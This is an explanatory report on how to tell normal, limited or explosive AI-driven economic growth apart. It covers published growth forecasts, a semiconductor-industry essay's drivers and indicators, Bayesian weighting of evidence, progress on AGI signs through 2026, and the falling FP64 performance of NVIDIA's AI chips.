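# Indicators for telling normal growth from limited or explosive economic transformation by AI

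## Three possible outcomes and the causes that separate them

Artificial intelligence (AI) will probably add to economic growth, but published forecasts range from less than 0.1 percentage points of added annual growth to total world growth of 30% a year. That range spans three outcomes. In *normal growth*, AI adds to growth as electricity and the personal computer did, and the growth rate stays within its historical range. In *limited transformation*, AI becomes a main source of growth, but bottlenecks in the rest of the economy keep growth from accelerating indefinitely. In *explosive growth*, the growth rate keeps rising, far above any rate in the historical record.

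Output statistics would eventually show which of the three outcomes had happened, but they come late. A forecaster who wants to know sooner has to look at causes, such as whether AI chips have other uses, who earns money from AI models, and which kinds of work AI has failed to speed up.

### What the outcomes mean in numbers

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years, according to Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). His longer study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double output every two to three years. Davidson takes this possibility seriously because of a feedback loop. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output, so growth sped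 up. The loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and labour stopped growing with output. AI that could replace workers might restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more machines.

Most forecasts are far more modest. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), collects fourteen, and nine never exceed 1.3 percentage points a year. The table gives ten of them. Some come from academic economists (Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, Anton Korinek with various co-authors), others from Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the research group Epoch AI. Total factor productivity, which appears in the first row, is the part of output that more labour and capital do not explain.

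| Forecast | Annual effect or rate | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | +0.07 points | US total factor productivity, ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | +0.15 points | US productivity and GDP, to 2035 |
| IMF (2025) | +0.2 points | Productivity in Europe, five years |
| OECD (2025) | +0.4 to 1.3 points | Labour productivity in highly exposed countries such as the US and UK |
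| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | +0.68 to 1.3 points | Productivity, ten years |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | +1.5 points | US labour productivity, ten years after wide adoption |
| BIS (2024) | +2.5 points | Output, if AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | +2.8 points | Output, if AI also speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18% | Total growth rate, if machines can do all work within 20 years |
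| Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) | 30% | Total growth rate of world output by 2035 |

Cunningham lists the last two rows as +18% and +30% in a column of "excess" growth, but his summaries of the two papers give these figures as total growth rates. Both figures are also model results that depend on stated assumptions. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect 30% growth in the US over the next ten years.

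The estimates at both ends of the table depend mostly on their assumptions. Acemoglu assumes that about 20% of US work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating each task saves about 27% of its labour cost. Because labour is only part of total cost, the gain is at most 0.71% over the decade. The calculation leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention.

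Korinek and Suh instead rank tasks by complexity and let an index of automation rise exponentially. Machines take over a task once the index passes its complexity. If every task is automated within 20 years, labour stops being scarce, growth rises about tenfold and wages fall by about 85%. Their business-as-usual scenario uses the same model but sets no upper limit on task complexity, so some work always remains that only people can do. The gap between 0.07 points and 18% therefore comes largely from different assumptions about how much work machines cannot do and how much that work matters.

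The work that AI doesn't speed up can greatly limit the overall gain. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI makes a share $s$ of a process $k$ times faster, the whole process runs $1/((1-s)+s/k)$ times faster. Even if AI speeds up 80% of the work without limit, the whole process runs at most five times faster. In the post's slow scenario, AI doubles the speed of researchers seeking new AI breakthroughs, and the economy of 2035 is still recognisably like today's.

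Survey forecasts fall near the bottom of the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance, and even if it happened, experts expected growth of only around 4%. Prominent insiders talk about much faster growth. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, on 10 to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more. Since the median forecast among the AI company employees surveyed was 2.5%, these quotations may be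 a poor guide to what people in the industry believe.

If "a main source of growth" means more than half of it, AI would have to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, because the Congressional Budget Office baseline that Baily and his co-authors use is 1.5%. Goldman Sachs's forecast is right at that threshold. However, the headline growth rate alone can't show whether AI is the main source of growth. If AI added one point while all other sources combined shrank to half a point, AI would be the main source, but total growth would still be an ordinary 1.5%.

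The upper boundary has a different problem, which is that Davidson's 30% is a fixed growth rate, while this report defines explosive growth as accelerating growth. An economy whose growth jumped to 15% and stayed there would be unlike any leading economy on record, but its transformation would still count as limited. One whose growth rose from 3% to 5% to 9% in successive decades might be on its way to explosive growth long before it reached 30%. The economist William Nordhaus has devised statistical tests for that kind of acceleration. The middle outcome also has advocates who hold it as a firm view rather than a compromise, including Will Rinehart, who titled a 2024 piece *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*.

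### An essay from the chip industry's point of view

Growth models can show how much depends on the bottlenecks, but they are less helpful for identifying which bottlenecks are real. "Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective", an essay by a writer who uses the name Muireall, lists candidates. Muireall posted it on 31 May 2023, the closing day of the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, wanted considerations that might change its views on AI timelines and risk. Schukraft (2023) reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it received 135 entries. The essay is not among the six listed in *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023).

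Muireall published a summary with the essay and later, in a comment under the LessWrong post on timelines, reduced the argument to eight *drivers* and 31 *indicators*. The account of the drivers below is based on both the summary and the comment. A driver is an underlying cause that limits AI's economic effect. An indicator is an observation that would raise or lower the estimated strength of a driver.

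The essay criticizes two well-known lines of work. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" (2020) used the human brain as a benchmark to estimate when there would be enough computing power to train an AI able to transform the economy. By Davidson's account, it put the chance at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson's own models address how such an AI would affect growth and how fast the feedback would run. Muireall argues that these models treat some of their most important parameters too briefly, and that someone who knows an industry from the inside can find considerations the models don't accommodate. Muireall doesn't object to abstraction in long-range forecasts, where extrapolating broad trends usually works better than reasoning about processes in detail. In a forum comment, Muireall was blunter and expressed general pessimism about how informative models like Davidson's can be.

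The essay is one person's scenario exercise, though Muireall would have preferred a panel with overlapping expertise. It uses examples chosen to make the drivers clear, but it does not weigh the evidence on them or supply better parameters. The eight drivers are therefore things to check rather than findings.

The essay does have a good precedent. Chipmakers have for decades designed new chips on computers built from earlier ones, a feedback loop much like the one people expect from AI. The industry grew faster than the world economy throughout that time, but never explosively. The present boom has not obviously changed this. Deloitte's *Semiconductor Industry Outlook* puts growth in chip sales at 22% in 2025 and forecasts 26% in 2026, which would bring sales to US$975 billion. Its figure of US$2 trillion by 2036 implies growth of only about 7% a year over the following decade. These figures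 measure sales in dollars, which also rise when chip prices rise.

It is less clear how well the precedent applies to AI. Muireall points out that AI relies more on software, where intellectual property gives less lasting protection from competitors, and that AI might replace labour far more effectively than chips ever did. The second difference seems more important, because Davidson's feedback loop depends on AI replacing labour. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, the economist Matt Clancy observes that earlier transformative technologies arrived without explosive growth. He also notes that economists do not usually attribute past accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. There is therefore very little historical evidence on whether such an influx would accelerate growth.

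### Models and the chips they run on

In *training*, a computer works through a large body of data and adjusts a model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, until the model does its task well. *Inference*, also called deployment, is running the finished model for users. A developer pays for training before the model earns anything, while the cost of inference rises with use. An *open-weight model* has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access.

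Training and inference both run mainly on *accelerators*, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processors (TPUs). Moving data is a major difficulty. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) explains that representing information in the wires that lead to and from a chip takes several orders of magnitude more energy than representing it inside the chip, which pushes designers to put more functions on a single chip. They keep whatever must stay outside the chip close to it. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM), for example, consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the accelerator to supply it with data quickly.

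### Drivers that limit how much companies will bet

In Muireall's first scenario, AI contributes to normal growth because companies are unwilling to make bets large or long-term enough for anything more. Four factors could cause this.

**1A, specialisation in one paradigm.** Chips, software and data centres may all be designed for one way of building models. If a better method needs different hardware, much of the existing stock loses its value, and if demand for AI falls, the owners have few other uses for it. Both risks make it dangerous to build a lot at once.

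**1B, lumpy capital projects.** AI research and production may depend on projects that come only in large units. A half-built chip factory makes no chips, and a training run that stops too early may yield nothing anyone can sell. A company cannot try out a small part of such a project first, so it makes fewer attempts and waits longer between them.

**1C, profits that are hard to capture.** A developer may spend a great deal on training, only for rivals to offer nearly the same thing for less by using an open-weight model or *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Competition then pushes prices down towards the cost of inference, and the developer never recovers the cost of training. Customers gain, at least for a while, but the next round of investment suffers. Muireall thinks a strong open-source community and publicly owned AI services could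 slow AI for this reason wherever progress needs large capital projects.

**1D, uncertain returns from scaling new methods.** A method that works in a small experiment may fail at full scale, and the only way to find out may be to pay for a full-scale trial. In chipmaking, for example, moving a new type of device from focused research to volume production has taken roughly 10 to 12 years, whereas a good software idea can often come into wide use within a few years with relatively little trouble.

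### Drivers that limit what AI can speed up

Muireall's second scenario is limited transformation. Funding continues and AI drives growth, but AI doesn't speed up enough of the other things that AI research and production need, such as factories, equipment, power, and experiments.

**2A, limited generality.** AI may be excellent at some work and poor at closely related work, and each field may have its own obstacle, which people have to overcome one at a time. Gains then arrive field by field, and the fields where AI is still poor hold back the rest.

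**2B, limited headroom.** There may be little room left for improvement. Chipmakers already work close to physical limits in many respects, and even a very clever designer cannot get far past them.

**2C, serial physical bottlenecks.** Some steps cannot be hurried and must happen in order. A company must build a factory before it can install machines there, and install the machines before it can tune them. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the US, assumes AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed and also has humanoid robots. It estimates that chip manufacturing would then grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 7%. The estimate illustrates how a huge gain in thinking speed could produce only a small gain in output, but it is weak evidence about a whole decade because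 it comes from one person and covers less time than many construction projects take.

**2D, experiment that theory cannot replace.** When nobody can calculate whether a new material or process will work, someone has to test it. AI may propose better experiments but still have to wait for the results. If simulation became accurate enough to replace laboratory tests, both this driver and 2C would weaken a lot.

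### How to read a coded indicator

Each of the 31 indicators has one or more codes. A plus sign means that the observation strengthens the driver, and a minus sign means that it weakens it. For example, "Training and deployment use different specialized infrastructure" is coded +1A and +1B because separate equipment is more specialised and means more large projects to pay for. The observation that the same hardware leads in AI training, inference and traditional scientific computing is coded −1A.

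A plus sign counts against rapid growth, because every driver is an obstacle to it. A minus sign means that an indicator weakens an obstacle. For example, early leaders gaining monopoly power over their field is coded −1C because it makes large investments in AI easier to recover, though it might be unwelcome for many other reasons.

Adding up pluses and minuses would also be a mistake. Fourteen indicators carry plus signs and seventeen carry minus signs, and they are spread very unevenly over the drivers. Specialisation (1A) appears in eleven indicators and limited generality (2A) in three. A tally would therefore mainly measure the state of AI hardware, although the generality of AI is at least as important to the economy. How far a single observation should move a forecast depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation under one outcome divided by its probability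 under another.

The two scenarios can also overlap. Profits could be hard to capture (1C) while factory construction limits growth (2C). If drivers 1A to 1D are strong, normal growth is likely however strong the others are, because the investment that would run into the physical bottlenecks never takes place. If 1A to 1D are weak and some of 2A to 2D are strong, limited transformation becomes more likely. By Amdahl's law, one severe bottleneck can be enough.

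If all eight drivers turned out to be weak, explosive growth would remain possible but unproven. The list focuses on chips and investment and leaves out other kinds of obstacles. Regulators might keep AI out of large parts of the economy, developers might fail to make their systems reliably do what people want, and customers might keep paying for human work.

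## Writing an indicator that can fail, and weighing it

One of Muireall's indicators is that robotics problems such as navigation and manipulation "are solved". Two people could look at the same robots in 2030 and disagree about whether that had happened. Many of the other indicators are also too vague to settle such disagreements, so a forecaster has to make them more precise before using the list.

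### From a vague sign to a test

The procedure has five steps, and the order matters.

1. Name the driver that the observation bears on.
2. State the observation in one sentence.
3. Fix the measure, the source that publishes it, the threshold and the date.
4. Write down how probable the observation is under normal growth, under limited transformation and under explosive growth.
5. Only then look at the data.

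People who look first tend to choose a threshold that the data have just passed, and to remember having expected it.

Muireall codes the robotics indicator −2C because capable robots would weaken the serial physical bottlenecks. But the word "solved" in the indicator is so vague that a video of a robot folding laundry might satisfy an enthusiast, while a sceptic could hold out indefinitely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* deals with this problem by counting a capability as achieved only when an AI system matches people on cost and reliability. That standard is much better, but somebody still has to judge whether a robot meets it.

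Using a published statistic avoids the need for a judge. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates output per hour for companies that put up industrial buildings. If robots could move around a building site and handle materials as cheaply as people, those companies would need fewer hours of human work for each building. The rewritten indicator could be: "In the Bureau's first estimate for 2033, output per hour in US industrial building construction is at least 50% higher than in 2025." That is growth of 5.2% a year, which would be very fast for an industry with a long record of weak productivity growth.

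The new version also has faults. It would miss robots that work only in warehouses, and prefabricated buildings could raise the figure without any robots. It also measures labour, whereas driver 2C is about waiting, such as the time concrete takes to cure, which robots don't shorten. The probabilities in step 4 should reflect these faults. Because of prefabrication, the probability of the observation under normal growth is a little above zero. The observation fits limited transformation fairly well, since robots could save a lot of labour without shortening the whole schedule by much.

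The three outcomes also need a date, because explosive growth that began in 2090 would not show up in construction data for 2033. In the examples below, the outcomes refer to the period up to 2040.

Forecasts written this way are useful even when they turn out wrong. AI 2027, a scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027, contained many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, found that progress on the quantitative measures in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A vaguer scenario would have supported only the conclusion that things were going more or less as expected.

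### How far one observation should move a forecast

All the probabilities in this part and the next are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster starts with 50% on normal growth, 35% on limited transformation and 15% on explosive growth. Bayes's rule gives the new probability of each outcome $O_i$ after an observation $E$:

$$P(O_i \mid E) = \frac{P(O_i)\,P(E \mid O_i)}{\sum_j P(O_j)\,P(E \mid O_j)}$$

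The forecaster multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by the probability of seeing the observation if that outcome were true, then rescales the three results so they add up to 100%.

The table applies two observations separately to the starting forecast. The first is Muireall's indicator that companies train and run models on different specialised equipment, and the second is the jump in construction productivity.

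| | Normal growth | Limited transformation | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Probability of separate equipment | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Forecast if equipment is separate | 54% | 33% | 12% |
| Probability of construction jump | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Forecast if construction jumps | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| Forecast if it does not | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Separate equipment barely changes the forecast, because it fits the other two outcomes almost as well as it fits normal growth. The likelihood ratio of normal to explosive growth is only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. For the construction jump, the likelihood ratio of explosive to normal growth is 0.8/0.02, or 40, which raises the odds of explosive against normal growth from 0.3 to 12. The likelihood ratio of explosive growth to limited transformation is only about 2.7, so a construction jump would nearly rule out normal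 growth but leave the forecaster quite unsure which of the other two was happening.

The last row is easy to forget. A forecaster who gives the construction jump an 80% probability under explosive growth has to lower their forecast of explosive growth if the jump fails to appear. Before the data come out, the forecast has a 23.5% chance of rising to 51% and a 76.5% chance of falling to 4%, and the weighted average is the original 15%. Anyone who thinks an indicator can only raise their forecast has made a mistake in the probabilities.

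The same arithmetic helps choose which indicators to write. On average, learning the result of the construction test would move the probability of explosive growth by about 17 percentage points up or down, while learning whether equipment is separate would move it by about 4. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a more formal version of this idea in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three forecasters with strong records and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average question of this kind resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the AI questions with the most engagement on two forecasting platforms. Only eight forecasters supplied the probabilities behind that comparison, and the outcome was human extinction by 2100, so the ratio may not hold for economic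 growth. The result still suggests that popular questions are a poor starting point for choosing indicators.

People will also disagree about the probabilities in step 4. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the questions most informative to sceptics were fairly distinct from those most informative to people worried about AI. Sceptics ranked questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm highly, while the worried group tended to choose questions about alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Two forecasters who disagree about growth should therefore each write down their own three probabilities. They may find that they agree on the facts and differ only on what the facts would mean.

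### Several signs with one cause

If two observations are independent within each outcome, the forecaster can multiply their probabilities. Construction productivity and separate AI equipment might be close to independent in this way. A forecaster who saw both would assign 5% to normal growth, 48% to limited transformation and 47% to explosive growth.

Many signs of an AI boom are far from independent, though. Suppose that data-centre spending, accelerator sales and sales of high-bandwidth memory all rise sharply, and that each rise has a probability of 0.3 under normal growth, 0.6 under limited transformation and 0.9 under explosive growth. Higher data-centre spending alone would move the starting forecast to 30% for normal growth, 42% for limited transformation and 27% for explosive growth. If the forecaster treats all three signs as independent and multiplies their probabilities, the forecast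 becomes 7%, 38% and 55%, which makes explosive growth the most likely outcome.

But most of the accelerators go into those data centres, and the memory sits beside the accelerators. Once spending has risen, the other two increases are nearly certain under any outcome. The correct calculation uses the probability of each sign *given the signs already counted*:

$$P(A,B,C \mid O) = P(A \mid O)\,P(B \mid A,O)\,P(C \mid A,B,O)$$

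Suppose that, after the rise in spending, each of the other two signs has a probability of 0.90 under normal growth, 0.93 under limited transformation and 0.95 under explosive growth. The forecast is then 29% for normal growth, 43% for limited transformation and 29% for explosive growth, almost the same as after spending alone. Counting the same cause three times had nearly doubled the probability of explosive growth.

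Many of the indicators on Muireall's list bear on specialisation, so one change in chip design could affect several of them at once. The practical solution is to group indicators by cause, update only on the best-measured one in each group, and use the others to check that measurement. It's also informative when indicators that normally move together diverge. For example, if spending rose while the number of accelerators sold stayed flat, companies might be paying higher prices or spending the money on buildings and power.

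### Newman's signs of fast progress

In January 2025, Steve Newman published a list of signs of how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, in *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (cross-posted as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*). The list is now old enough to check against events. Newman defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. To find the signs, he described the slowest and fastest routes to AGI that he could defend, then looked for observable differences between them.

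In the slow scenario, "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, keep improving on well-defined tasks with right and wrong answers, but the gains don't extend to messier work. Problems that take people more than a few hours are especially hard for them. Agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, mostly disappoint. Companies may cut investment for a while.

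In the fast scenario, AI systems generate much of their own training data and take over most of the work of running experiments, so computing power can substitute for both data and researchers. Agents come into wide use in 2026. Even in this scenario, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a lucky run of breakthroughs and other favourable surprises. He reasoned that there had been one major breakthrough in the roughly 22 months between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, and that AGI needed several more.

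Newman expected that a world on the fast route would see major progress on many of his signs in 2025 and on "more or less all of them in 2026". By October 2026 the results were mixed.

**Hard mathematics benchmarks.** This sign came true, though mostly in 2026. Newman suggested that models might get "unambiguously superhuman" scores on tests such as Epoch AI's FrontierMath. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score on the hardest tier was about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Newman defined "superhuman" as beating the score that elite specialists would get if each took the problems in their own field. With only one of the 43 problems missed, specialists had almost no room to do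 better, but a model also had little room to beat them by a clear margin.

Whether **reasoning gains extend beyond mathematics and code** is still in dispute. Wiblin (2026), in a review recorded in July, says that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. He calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Attempts to measure that gap include simulated vending machines and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

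Newman wanted **data-centre spending** to keep growing geometrically, and it has grown very fast. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending 77% above their 2025 total of $410 billion. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites $448.2 billion for 2025, but that figure includes Oracle, so comparing it with the $725 billion would understate the growth. Both totals also cover things other than data centres. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) links to an Epoch AI estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which also suggests that spending has grown very fast.

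Newman asked for "widespread adoption" of agents but gave no number. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Whether this passes depends on what "widespread" means. Newman also wanted agents to plan coherently over several hours. METR, which measures how long a task AI can handle, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completes half of the tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. Succeeding half the time isn't enough for most unsupervised work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed human intervention.

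**A breakthrough every year** is an indicator nobody can grade. Newman wanted advances comparable to reasoning models, preferably ones that let AI keep learning as it works, but he also allowed a "breakthrough" to come from gradual progress that crosses an unseen threshold. In the comments on his post, one reader counted seven comparable advances in about ten years, and Newman conceded that he had used the word vaguely. Continuous learning is almost as hard to define. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) names memory and continuous learning as possible missing pieces, but adds that this is debatable because ChatGPT already has a form of memory.

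Overall, these results fit the fast scenario better than the slow one. The most striking result, the high FrontierMath score, does little to distinguish the two because Newman's slow scenario also includes ever more impressive scores on FrontierMath. METR's estimate is more useful because in the slow scenario AI struggles with tasks longer than a few hours. Performance on messy work would distinguish the scenarios best, but the evidence on it is still unclear.

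### What fast AI progress implies for growth

Newman's list is about how soon AGI will arrive, while a growth forecaster wants to know how AI will affect the economy. Most of his signs could appear under any of the three growth outcomes, because the work AI can't do might still limit growth.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* suggests that the link between AI capabilities and growth may be weak. Economists forecast US growth to 2030 under three scenarios for AI capabilities. Their median forecasts were 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Differences between the scenarios accounted for only 5.1% of the total variance in the economists' forecasts, and the rest was variance within scenarios. If these economists are right, learning how rapid AI progress had been would on average remove about a twentieth of the variance in a growth forecast.

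The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios in that calculation, which hides any difference between the two. They also capped growth at 10% in the pooled forecasts to keep outliers from dominating the variance, though some experts had forecast much higher growth. The 5.1% therefore applies to fairly ordinary growth rates and may understate how much capabilities matter for explosive growth.

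Cunningham drew the opposite conclusion from his collection of forecasts, arguing that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about the economics. Both findings could be right, because they rest on different material. Cunningham compared published models, whose results depend largely on assumptions about how much work machines can do. The survey respondents disagreed about adoption, regulation and bottlenecks even when given the same description of AI. For a forecaster looking only a few years ahead, the survey seems the better guide, because slow adoption has less time to catch up.

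Newman's capability signs should thus count together as one modest piece of evidence, because they all result from improvements in the models. If a forecaster gave the whole group a probability of 0.5 under normal growth, 0.8 under limited transformation and 0.95 under explosive growth, a starting forecast of 50%, 35% and 15% would become 37%, 42% and 21%. These numbers are again illustrative, but the change is much smaller than a reader of AI news might expect.

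### Timing, definitions and control of the data

*Leading indicators*, such as benchmark scores and data-centre spending, change before economic growth does, and *lagging indicators*, such as productivity and GDP, change afterwards. Leading indicators give earlier evidence, but their connection to growth is looser.

Mixing the two leads to mistakes in both directions. McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37% while the use of agents rose. An optimist could dismiss the flat share as a delay, and a sceptic could treat it as proof that agents don't work. Economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed to delays of several decades between earlier technologies and their effects on productivity. But if any delay is acceptable, a missing effect can never count against the theory.

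The solution is to write down the expected delay between capable AI and a visible effect on productivity for each outcome. Under normal growth, a ten-year delay would be unsurprising. Explosive growth by 2040 needs much shorter delays, because the output from each round of growth has to be invested in the next. Five years of excellent AI with ordinary productivity growth would therefore considerably lower the probability of explosive growth, but would hardly change the probability of normal growth relative to limited transformation.

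Forecasters who don't write down their expectations often follow the prevailing mood. The 80,000 Hours article *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expectations of imminent AGI spread in late 2024 and early 2025, faded in the second half of 2025, then returned among many experts in early 2026. It argues that AI itself had just become a bit more useful every month.

A fixed threshold can also lose its meaning when the measure changes. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI published a corrected benchmark after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. METR's measure of the length of task that AI can handle has also changed. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that this length would double about every 170 days over the following two years. A few months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January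 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March METR applied a correction that cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It is hard to tell how much of the gap between 170 and 89 days came from faster progress and how much from the new version of the measure. An indicator should therefore name the edition of its source and state what happens if the publisher revises it.

Even a fixed claim can be ambiguous. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, marks down one of his claims about closed models by reading it broadly. The scorecard acknowledges that the claim remains true if it means only that the very best models stay proprietary. The broad reading is defensible because Aschenbrenner's policy conclusions depend on it, but he could have prevented the dispute by stating which reading he meant.

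Companies also control some of the measures that describe them. Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, and he doubted that anyone outside the leading developers could see the answer. Anthropic now reports, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic defined "leads" itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The figure may well be right, but the company benefits from appearing to be far ahead.

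A forecaster can include this problem in the probabilities. Suppose a genuine speed-up has a probability of 0.9 under explosive growth and 0.3 under normal growth, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that the company would publish an equally impressive figure half the time without a genuine speed-up. Such a figure then has a probability of 0.95 under explosive growth and 0.65 under normal growth, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

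## Checking whether AI chips still serve other computing

Specialisation (Driver 1A) is one of the easier drivers to measure because chipmakers publish the speed of each accelerator and customers can test the published figures. According to two of Muireall's indicators, the driver is weaker if the same hardware leads in both AI and traditional scientific computing, and stronger if specialised hardware dominates AI.

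Traditional scientific computing is mostly simulation, for example of weather, airflow over a wing or electrons in a material. Much of it uses *FP64*, or double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 significant decimal digits. A simulation may repeat the same step millions of times, and with fewer digits the rounding errors can grow until they spoil the result. AI models work with much less precise numbers, and developers now use *FP8*, with 8 bits per number, for both training and inference. FP64 performance on the leading AI chips is therefore a practical test of whether they still serve scientific computing.

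### Why chips specialise

The circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. FP64 numbers have 53 significant binary digits and one common kind of FP8 number has 4, so by this rough rule an FP64 multiplier takes up about 175 times as much silicon as an FP8 multiplier. A designer who keeps many FP64 multipliers on a chip gives up a lot of the low-precision arithmetic that AI customers pay for.

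The article *Defying Moore* lists FP64 among the hardware that a chip for deep learning can do without. It estimates that moving from a 12-nanometre manufacturing process to a 3-nanometre one speeds up typical language-model work by at most 2.9 times, compared with the 8 times traditionally expected. An AI-only design on the old process could beat NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which use newer processes. These results come from models and simulations, but they show that as smaller transistors bring less benefit, designers have more reason to remove whatever AI doesn't use.

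In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue that this incentive could split up computing. For decades, sales of general-purpose processors paid for better processors, which attracted more users and more sales. Once improvement slows, users whose work suits specialised chips leave and take their money with them. General-purpose processors then improve even more slowly, which gives other users a reason to leave too. Computing ends up with a "fast lane" of well-funded specialised chips and a "slow lane" for everyone else.

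In their model, specialised chips also pay off at much lower volumes when general-purpose processors improve more slowly. When general-purpose processors improved by 48% a year, a specialised chip that ran 100 times faster paid off only if its maker built about 83,000 of them, and a chip that was twice as fast needed about a million. At 8% a year, the pace from 2008 to 2013, those thresholds fell to 15,000 and 81,000.

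GPUs are specialised chips too, but scientists and AI developers have been able to share them. If AI is now splitting the GPU market, the split should appear in FP64.

### Native FP64 speed by generation

The table gives speeds in teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second). The figures are from Matsuoka's *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), which takes them mainly from NVIDIA's specifications. "Native" FP64 runs on circuits built for it.

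| NVIDIA chip | Native FP64 | FP8 | FP8 speed divided by FP64 speed | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | 34 | 1,979 | 58 | 3.35 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 40 | 4,500 | 113 | about 8 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | about 1.3 | 5,000 | about 3,800 | 8 |
| Rubin | about 33 | 17,500 | 530 | 22 |

Other documents support most of these numbers. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet also gives 34 teraflops, and the H200 has the same processor with more memory. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) list 37 teraflops for the B200. For Rubin, NVIDIA (2026) announced 5 petaflops (5,000 teraflops) of native FP64 from up to 144 GPUs, or about 35 teraflops each, which is consistent with 33 given rounding.

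The B300 is the clearest case of a chip designed for AI at the expense of scientific computing. *TACC's "Horizon" Supercomputer Sets The Pace For Academic Science*, in The Next Platform, called it "a very bad choice for an HPC center" (high-performance computing) unless the centre would use it only to run AI models.

Rubin's native FP64 speed is higher than the B300's but only about the same as the H100's, while FP8 speed has risen almost ninefold since the H100. The comparison with the H100 is worse for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The H100's *tensor cores*, units built for this job, reach 67 teraflops in FP64, while the B200 reaches 40. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists only an emulated figure, meaning that software produces the FP64 result from lower-precision operations.

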